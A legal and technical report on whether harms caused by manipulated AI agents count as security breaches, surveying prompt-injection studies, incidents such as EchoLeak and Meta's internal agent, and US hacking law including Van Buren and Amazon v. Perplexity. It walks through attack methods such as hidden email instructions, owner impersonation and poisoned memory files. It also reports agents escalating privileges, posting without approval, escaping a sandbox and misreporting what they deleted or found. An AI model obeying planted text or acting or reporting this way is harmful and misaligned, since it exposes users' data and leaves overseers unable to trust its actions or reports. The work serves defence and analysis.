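# Whether harms caused by a manipulated AI agent count as security breaches

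## How an outsider can turn an agent's own access against its owner

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing account settings. It needs access to real accounts, records or money to do its work. An outsider without this access can sometimes get the agent to use it on their behalf, without guessing a password or getting past a firewall. Strangers took over Instagram accounts this way in spring 2026 by asking Meta's support chatbot for help with accounts that were not theirs, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026).

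Whether such harm counts as a security breach matters because a breach creates legal obligations. Many laws impose a notification duty, which requires an organisation to tell a regulator, the affected people or a business partner about an incident within a set time. Each law has its own definition of a reportable incident, and most of those definitions are older than AI agents. The same event can meet one law's definition but not another's.

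### Agents and their privileges

A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, a program reads that text, runs any tool the text names, such as a mailbox search or a refund, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's parts as a model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. Designers intend agents to run without continuous human intervention, so often nobody is watching when an agent acts.

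An agent's privileges are the permissions and credentials that an organisation or user has given it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants these privileges, as distinct from the company that built the model. A deployer creates an account for the agent and gives it a role, or issues it a token, a secret string that other software accepts in place of a password. An individual user does much the same by clicking "allow" to link an agent to a mailbox. From then on, the mail server or payment system carries out the agent's requests if the credential is valid, without checking why the agent made them.

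Deployers tend to give agents more access than they need. The agencies cite a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe organisations that review an agent's permissions only at launch.

### Why a language model may obey text it was only meant to read

The model generally receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched (an email, a web page, a CV) as one continuous input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes agent hijacking to this lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

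Older software had a version of the same problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database can never run a surname as a command. In the December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix. He reasons that a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently marks some text as instructions and other text as material to work on. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, label outside text as data, or scan for suspicious content.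 These measures make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that they will never solve the problem as the database fix did.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3 percent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, the attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the assistant marks a critical deadline notice as read and returns a harmless-looking summary, so the owner may not learn for weeks that anything happened.

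Dziemian and colleagues point out that these rates are an upper bound on how often a single message succeeds, because contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, but an attacker who can send a hundred thousand emails does not need a high success rate. Although the models in that contest are about a year old, newer ones are still vulnerable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers reran the competition through August 2026, with scenarios that include leaks of private data and unintended payments. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in the result, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

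### Impostors and hidden instructions

If a support agent's job is to help customers change their email addresses and the checks around it are weak, it will change an address for somebody who falsely claims to be the customer. The request needs no trick wording, because the agent is doing the task its deployer gave it.

In prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in a message, page or file that an agent reads during another task, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. David C uses the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system, because the recruiter feeds the CV in. *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts prompt injection among the main AI-powered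 threats to organisations. The people who plant such text are not always criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, which it had done as part of its anti-abuse measures.

Definitions of prompt injection vary somewhat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recognises a direct form, in which a user types the malicious content into the system. A hostile customer who does this is very similar to an impostor, except that the customer tries to override the agent's instructions, while the impostor only lies to it about the facts.

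Lies about the facts are hard to screen for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim may be true, and the email contains no rogue command for a filter to detect. They ran two injection filters over 8,400 emails, half of which asserted some authority for the agent to act, and the filters told the halves apart about as accurately as random guessing. They also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind, since an agent that rejects all claims of approval will reject the genuine ones too.

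The argument depends heavily on the agent having no way to check what it is told. A call to the department head would confirm whether the refund was approved, and a code sent to the customer's old address would verify most account changes. One of the paper's results also points to a more basic failure. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to 54 percent of the emails that asserted authority and just under 50 percent of those that did not, so it often overstepped its instructions even without a claim of authority, and the claim added little.

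### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is decades older than language models. It is named after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a three-page article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file in which it should save debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were also in that directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place to save the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

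The customer's own permissions would not have let him do this. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with "no way to keep them apart". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would have had to use the customer's key for the customer's output, and the customer had no key to the billing file.

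An AI agent is in the same position as the compiler, except that engineers could fix the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises deployers to limit what an agent can do, because they can't rely on screening what it reads. He also relays a rule that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An office assistant that reads mail from strangers and can also open the customer database breaks that rule.

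The six agencies describe a hypothetical attack on a purchasing department. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses carefully worded requests to get it to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

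### Cases that look similar

When an outsider manipulates an agent, the agent uses privileges it legitimately holds to do what the outsider wants, against the interest of whoever granted those privileges.

If a thief copies an agent's token and uses it to log in as the agent, the agent itself has done nothing. This is an ordinary case of stolen credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that it happens when organisations never change an agent's keys, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

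An agent can also do damage with no outsider involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. In early 2026, an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to people without proper authorisation. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes that incident to the agent itself. An error may expose the data just as much as an attack would, but it involves no deceiver whose lack of authority could make the access unlawful.

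Finally, some agents are themselves the intruders and never held valid privileges in the system they entered. *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a researcher's testing agent escaped its sandbox and pulled customer records from the software company WorkOS. Headlines about "agentic" breaches often concern this sort of event. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data.

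### Two kinds of definition

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can read it, integrity means data and systems change only as entitled people intend, and availability means they are there when needed. A manipulated agent can damage any of the three. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

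An engineer would call an outsider's misuse of an agent's access a security failure, however the outsider got in. Legal definitions differ on whether the method matters. Intrusion-based definitions require that someone got into a system without permission, while outcome-based definitions cover any disclosure, alteration, loss or misuse of data or systems, whatever the cause. A burglar who breaks into a records office and takes a file satisfies both. A caller who tricks the clerk into mailing him the file satisfies the outcome-based definition, but satisfies the intrusion-based one only if a court treats deceiving the clerk as a way of getting in.

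An outsider who manipulates an agent can obtain something he is not entitled to even though every login is valid. The agent has its deployer's permission to open the customer file, the mail server accepts a genuine token, and the access logs record no outsider in the system. The access was authorised if judged by the agent's permissions, but not if judged by the outsider's. The agent's permission can also be read as limited from the start, since the deployer let it open the file only to serve customers. Much of the legal difficulty lies in deciding which of these readings a given statute supports.

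### Four test incidents

The following incidents are invented. They differ in how the outsider reaches the agent, what is lost and who granted the privileges.

In Incident A, a company's support agent changes the email addresses on 1,000 customer accounts at the request of impostors, who claim to be the customers and plant no instructions anywhere. Integrity fails immediately because the account details are now wrong. Confidentiality may also fail, depending on what the impostors can see, or do see, once password resets go to their own addresses.

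In **Incident B**, an AI office assistant reads an incoming email that contains a hidden instruction, follows it, and sends the records of 600 customers to an address outside the company. The person who wrote the email never logs in to anything. CAISI has tested a very similar scenario, in which a hijacked agent sends all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient.

**Incident C.** An outsider persuades a payments agent that a fake supplier is genuine, and the agent pays the supplier $2 million. The outsider compromises no tool, unlike the attacker in the agencies' procurement scenario. The incident involves no personal data, so any duty to report it has to come from a law other than data protection law.

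In Incident D, a private person links a browser agent to her own accounts. The agent opens a page containing a planted instruction and sends her messages to a stranger, including the ones her friends wrote to her. She is a victim even though she gave the agent access herself, and so are her friends, who gave it no access.

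## Establishing what the agent did and on whose instruction

When an organisation's agent misbehaves, the organisation usually sees only the result, such as a changed account or an email that should not have been sent. Whether a law treats that result as a breach depends on the facts behind it. Once someone has confirmed that there was an incident, an investigator has to find out where the instruction came from, whether the agent's privileges covered the action, which control should have stopped it, what the agent disclosed, altered, deleted or paid, and who received it.

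### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victim

In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed a flaw, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email containing hidden instructions. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, so it reads the email without the user clicking anything. It follows the instructions and pulls sensitive data out of internal files, then hides where the instructions came from so the user can't trace what happened. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in the researchers' test the data left inside a web request that the attacker could observe.

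This is nearly the same as Incident B, except that nobody has identified a victim. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported the flaw in time for a fix "before our customers were impacted". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that, according to Microsoft's disclosure, no attacker had exploited it in the wild. On this evidence, EchoLeak was a vulnerability and not a breach under either an intrusion-based or an outcome-based definition, because no attacker got in and no customer's data leaked.

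Accounts of EchoLeak do not always distinguish what an attacker could do from what an attacker did. *The Regulatory Cliff Edge* (2026), from Kroll, a consultancy that sells AI security testing, uses EchoLeak to show how the 72-hour notification rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "plays out in practice", as though a customer had lost data. Microsoft's official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, is that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network", which describes only what an attacker could do. Microsoft uses the word "unauthorized" even though the attack runs on Copilot's valid access, but the wording of a bug notice won't settle how a court reads a statute.

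The absence of victims is open to some doubt. Aim found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft took about five months to close it, after an incomplete fix in April. Goldman quotes Microsoft's conclusion about its customers but doesn't say how the company checked. A customer that found one of these emails in its archive, along with a matching outbound request, would have its own incident to assess.

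### Where the instruction came from

An instruction can come from the agent's owner, from an outsider who talks to the agent, or from text that an outsider left for it to read. The agent may also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents routine tasks and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file or a dead web link, with no attacker involved. In 64.9 percent of 2,000 runs the agent did something unsafe, such as searching through unrelated files or emailing third parties, and half the time it did not tell the user. Strange behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The 64.9 percent figure is not a failure rate for agents in normal use, because every run included a simulated fault.

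Meta's internal incident of March 2026 also involved no outsider. The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report, reported that a software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could open sensitive company and user data they were not cleared to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

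Press coverage mostly blamed a rogue agent. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, doesn't mention the employee who followed the agent's advice. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson who held that employee mainly responsible, saying the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta has an interest in blaming a person rather than its product, but the two accounts are compatible. The agent posted without permission, and a human then made the technical change that exposed the data.

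A conversation may show the owner's name even when an outsider gave the instruction. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave each one an owner, an email account, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on its own machine. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents by talking to them, often as someone other than the owner. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with him, it compared his user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, and refused. In a new private channel it accepted the name, and he got it to delete its memory and configuration files and hand over administrative access. Anyone who checked only the display name would conclude that the owner had given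 those instructions.

The harmful instruction can also be stored separately from the message that triggers the agent. Another researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory file. He later edited the document to add "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. He then had only to ask the agent whether it knew what day it was. The agent tried to make other agents shut down, and it removed people from the server after he added a list of banned members. The last prompt before the damage looks harmless, so an investigator has to follow the link in the memory file to find the cause.

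Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to estimate how often agents fail, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of the attacks they recorded failed, including instructions hidden in an image and a fake system broadcast in encoded text. Their agents also had far looser permissions than a careful company would grant. The study shows that these routes exist, but an investigator can't use it to estimate how likely it is that an outsider used one of them in a given case.

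If the investigator mistakes an error for an attack, the organisation may report an intrusion that never happened. Treating an attack as a malfunction is more serious, because the organisation may miss a notification duty under an intrusion-based law, and it leaves the attacker's text where the agent will read it again.

### Whether the agent's privileges covered the action

"Permitted" can mean that the software allowed an action or that the deployer wanted the agent to be able to take it. In Incident B only the first is true, so an investigator needs both the agent's settings and whatever the deployer wrote down about its job.

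The settings can conflict over what the agent was allowed to do. In one test by Jha and colleagues, the user asked for a summary of a file that the agent's account could not read, on a machine that would grant administrator rights without a password. Magentic-One, an agent system running on GPT-5, escalated its own privileges in 14 of 18 runs. Whether it exceeded its privileges depends on whether one treats the file restriction or the passwordless administrator access as the deployer's decision.

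Sometimes the agent's privileges are irrelevant. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that Meta's agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a human who trusted its output (*Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*). An audit of what that agent could reach would have turned up nothing useful, because the permissions that mattered belonged to the employee.

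An investigator who records the agent's action as "authorised" because the credential was valid may close a case that a court would judge by the outsider's lack of authority. Recording it as "unauthorised" too quickly is also a mistake, because it may concede an element of a hacking offence that the organisation could have contested.

### Which control should have stopped it

Some controls are ordinary code. For example, a mail server can block every email the agent's account tries to send outside the company, however persuasive the request. Other controls, such as an instruction to be careful with strangers, depend on the model's judgement.

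Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) reports a test in which that difference mattered. Varonis, a security vendor, connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented business data and ran four phishing simulations against the agent. The test used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of written instructions, one of which told the agent to verify senders before acting on requests.

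In one simulation, an attacker using an outside Gmail address posed as a team lead named Dan and asked for access, claiming an emergency. The agent sent back cloud access keys and database passwords. In another, an attacker casually asked for the week's customer export, and the agent sent a file on 247 companies. Both attacks worked even when the agent had instructions to verify senders. Those instructions did stop a gift-card scam. Without them, the agent went to the scam's fake website and entered made-up details. The agent refused to authorise a malicious app posing as a timesheet service, whichever instructions it had.

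Varonis recommends enforced controls, such as human approval before an agent writes to an address for the first time. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the results support it. They are much weaker evidence about real incidents. Varonis wrote the emails and filled the mailbox, so it knew from the start who had sent each request and what data was there, whereas an investigator has to work out both. Four simulations on one set-up also can't show how often real attackers succeed, or how many companies already require approval. The data were fake, so the test was not itself a breach, although TechRadar's headline, *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, gives that impression.

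A code control can also work correctly and still fail to protect anyone. In the Instagram takeovers, as Tangermann describes them, the support chatbot changed the email address on an account, which let the hackers complete two-factor authentication themselves.

The type of control matters because some breach definitions cover only harm that results from a security failure. If a mail filter broke down, the failure is easy to identify. If the only safeguard was a sentence in the agent's instructions, the company may argue that its security held and the model merely made a bad choice. A regulator could answer that relying on that sentence was the failure. Under an intrusion-based law, an outsider who gets past a check in code looks more like an intruder than one who persuades the model.

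### What the agent disclosed or changed, and who received it

The agent's own account of the damage is unreliable. Shapira and colleagues planted a Social Security number and a bank account number in one agent's mailbox. A researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to list emails from the past 12 hours, and it listed six. When he asked it to check again, it listed 18. An organisation that relied on the first answer would have missed two-thirds of the emails.

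Claims of deletion need the same care. One agent, asked to erase an email containing a secret, reset its own mail software and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website, so in legal terms there was no loss of data. The owner did lose the use of the agent's email for a while, which may count as a loss of availability.

The kind of data often matters more than the amount. The same agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subject lines, and later the full text of nine. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026) notes that breach notification statutes generally apply to the unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers and financial account credentials. Under such a law, the nine message bodies could matter more than the whole list. Where a law sets a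 threshold by the number of people affected, a wrong count can also put an organisation on the wrong side of it. Incident C may involve no personal data, so the investigator needs the payment record instead.

People who could have seen the data did not necessarily see it. At Meta, those with access were employees. Meta told reporters that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* relays that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making data public. If no engineer opened a file, a law that requires acquisition may not apply, but a law that covers unauthorised access or exposure still might. The risk to users would have been much harder to dismiss if an outsider had also had access.

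### The records an investigator needs

Conventional breach investigators work largely from access logs, which record the account, the time, the file and whether the system allowed the request. These logs are useful in a case like Meta's, where the employees would have opened files under their own names, but much less useful when an agent opens the files. In Incident B, the log shows the assistant's account reading customer records and sending an email, as it does every working day. The entries are accurate, but they don't show that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

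To find that out, an investigator needs records of what went into the model and what came out.

| Record | What it helps to settle | How it can mislead or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the deployer's standing instructions | Who asked for what, and what limits the deployer had set | An impostor may appear under the owner's name |
| Content the agent retrieved | Whether an email, page or file contained the instruction | The outsider may edit or remove the original |
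| Tool calls, with their inputs and outputs | What the agent opened, changed, sent or paid | The agent's summary may not match them |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the software allowed the action, and which checks existed | Administrators often tighten them after an incident |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the decision | The provider may have replaced the model |

Many organisations will not have all of this evidence. Kroll states, without giving figures, that most agent deployments lack visibility into prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and intermediate planning steps. A supplier may also hold some of the evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that resembled EchoLeak. A crafted email could make the tool search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request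 went out from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no sign that anyone used it on real victims.

OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instruction and memory files, so an agent left running may overwrite evidence. Because a notification deadline can start once an organisation is legally aware of a breach, it makes sense to copy the records before interpreting them.

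### Why a rerun may not reproduce the event

If an organisation lacks good records, giving the agent the same email again may not show what it did the first time. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same input can lead to different actions. Jha and colleagues repeated each test for this reason. In the test with the unreadable file, OpenAI's Codex agent escalated its privileges in 6 of 18 runs across three wordings of the request. A single rerun would most likely not have shown the escalation, although the agent gave the user unsafe instructions in 12 of the 18 runs.

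The agent's history matters too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. One refused and the other complied. Each had its own memory and earlier conversations, which a fresh copy started by an investigator would lack.

The agent's own explanation is also limited evidence of what happened. After Varonis's agent had sent out the passwords, its reasoning trace included a statement that it had broken its instructions. That is consistent with what happened, but a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it finds in its own history. A successful rerun of the attack shows that the planted text could have caused the disclosure, but the organisation needs the original email and the tool calls that followed it to show that it did.

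## How courts read unauthorised access when the access holder was deceived

Once an investigator has the outsider's message and the tool calls that followed it, lawyers have to decide whether the outsider gained unauthorised access. Courts have worked out much of what that phrase means in cases under hacking laws, where most defendants either broke into a system or abused their own access. An outsider who gets an agent to use its access for him fits neither description well.

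### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Its central provision, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Someone with no right to be in the system, such as a stranger using a stolen password, acts "without authorization". Someone who may use the system "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining or altering information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". A violation is a crime, and some victims can also sue.

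Federal appeals courts disagreed for years about whether employees exceed their authorised access when they open files they are allowed to open, but for a forbidden reason. The Supreme Court settled the question in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. Ellis (2021) notes in *High Court Gets It Right* that he logged in with valid credentials, and he was entitled to search the database for police work. Prosecutors argued that he exceeded his authorised access by searching it for a private payment.

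The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's majority opinion, quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, describes "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a folder or database. If the gate is up for that person, motive is irrelevant. The majority was partly worried that the government's reading could make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* describes a related concern, that guilt would depend on whether an employer happened to word its policy as a limit on use or on access.

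In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies do too. This matters for agents because a deployer may give an agent technical access to every customer file and rely on a written instruction to keep strangers from benefiting from that access.

### The outsider who only sends a request

The case against the outsider in Incident B, who emailed a hidden instruction to an office assistant, starts with the fact that he could not have opened any of the 600 customer records himself, because the company keeps them behind a login. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a dispute about copying public web pages, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated a password requirement as the sort of barrier that separates closed parts of the web from open ones. Spill's *AI Agents and the CFAA* reproduces the passage.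 The defence from Van Buren doesn't help the outsider, because it protects people who misuse access they already have.

An insider also cannot simply lend access to someone else. In United States v. Nosal (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former executive at a recruitment firm whose associates had used a current employee's password with her consent. Only the firm could give permission, and it had withdrawn the executive's. The associates logged in themselves, whereas the emailer never does. Prosecutors can address this difference with section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, under which someone who wilfully causes an act is punishable as if he had done it, provided that doing it directly would have been a crime for him. That rule applies only to prosecutions, so a company suing the emailer could not use it.

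The emailer's lawyer would reply that he sent a message to an address that accepts messages from anybody. The Court in Van Buren took "access" to mean entering a system or a part of one, and he entered nothing. The agent opened the records, and it had the company's permission to do so. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* similarly warns companies that an injected instruction can reach a system "the attacker never touches directly".

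This defence is stronger in Incident A, where impostors ask a support agent to change customers' email addresses. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) discusses similar takeovers of Instagram accounts and concludes that Meta's assistant performed only "permitted operations", but did so for anyone who asked. A human support worker might have become suspicious and refused, but nobody had built an equivalent check into the software. If only technical barriers count as gates, there was no gate between the chat window and the account settings. But the defence fails once an impostor resets the password through the new address and logs in, because he has then entered a customer's account himself, which is unauthorised access on almost any reading.

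Incident B is the stronger case for liability if the agent is the only way to reach the records. In that case, the company had put a technical barrier around them, and the outsider used the agent to get past it.

The CFAA also makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and so intentionally cause damage without authorisation, even if the offender accesses nothing. The Act defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data. Changing the addresses on 1,000 accounts fits that definition fairly well, even if a court decides that the impostors only asked for the changes. Incident C, in which a payments agent sends $2 million to a fake supplier, is easier to prosecute as wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by false pretences over electronic communications and does not require proof of unauthorised access.

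Legal writers disagree about how well the CFAA covers these attacks. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that manipulating an AI system, including by prompt injection, is a form of cybercrime. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, describes the Act as designed for human actors who deliberately access a system, and calls for Congress to expand it to cover hidden instructions aimed at agents.

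In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI platform, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) includes a CFAA claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used dozens of prompt injections to make the model reveal how it worked, and impersonated a Florida medical provider to get around the platform's restrictions. OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case instead. The Pathway suit therefore ended without a judgment on prompt injection. Even a ruling for OpenEvidence might have settled little about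 prompt injection, since the court could have relied on the false identity alone.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In Amazon v. Perplexity, the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the CFAA, the agent did what its user wanted, and the website objected. That is almost the reverse of a case where someone manipulates an agent into acting against its user's wishes.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the Assistant, then sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which Facebook users'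 consent did not protect a company that kept using their accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August 2026. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, causing a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon failed to meet the access requirement. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that it had met the loss requirement in the lower court.

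The panel's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, running on the user's computer, exchanges data with Amazon. The judges took this account largely from a brief by the digital rights group EFF and others, and concluded that Perplexity's servers had never entered Amazon's.

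The panel also rejected the theory that the Assistant had entered Amazon's computers on Perplexity's behalf. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which the judges read as a person. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes their description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "[i]t is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The panel was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. Because the panel decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it did not need to decide whether any access was unauthorised, as the legal podcast *Law, disrupted* points out.

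Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The panel had sent the case back to the district court. Its ruling addressed only Amazon's likelihood of success, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to restrict its customers through terms of service.

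A lawyer for the emailer in Incident B would cite the panel's decision about Perplexity's servers, which guided the Assistant through Amazon's site. The judges did not treat that as access, and someone who sends a single instruction to another company's agent has arguably done less. A prosecutor would answer that if the agent is only a tool, some person must be using it to open the records, most likely whoever is directing it at the time. In Perplexity's case, that was the customer who had asked for help with her shopping. In Incident B, nobody at the company asked for 600 customer records to go to a stranger, so the prosecutor would argue that the emailer was directing the agent.

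The prosecutor has the better argument, since the panel's reasons for caution mostly don't apply. Convicting the emailer would not put ordinary users of agents at risk, and taking customer records from behind a login is much closer to hacking than comparison shopping is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) defends a user's right to act through an agent because the agent exercises an entitlement the user already holds, but the emailer has no entitlement to the records.

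The ruling is still a weak basis for predicting the outcome. The panel limited it to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) advises that the result may differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly rather than through the user's device. The agents in Incidents A to C could well run on a company's or supplier's servers.

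Treating the user as the person gaining access in every case would also be a mistake. In Incident D, a planted instruction makes a woman's browser agent send her messages to a stranger. If she automatically counts as the person who accessed her account, the access was authorised, because she had permission to use it. The panel's reasoning doesn't require that result, because the panel relied on the Assistant acting at the user's direction, and she never told her agent to send anything to the stranger.

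Amazon also lost under California's computer crime law, but that law may fit cases of manipulated agents better than the federal one does. Rijo notes that its definition of access may be broader than the federal definition and includes causing a computer to process data. The panel accepted that the law can apply to a person who causes access, but thought Amazon's customers were responsible for their own access. An outsider whose email starts the agent searching through customer records would find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible.

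### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, under the CFAA and the federal laws on wire fraud and identity fraud. The order expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

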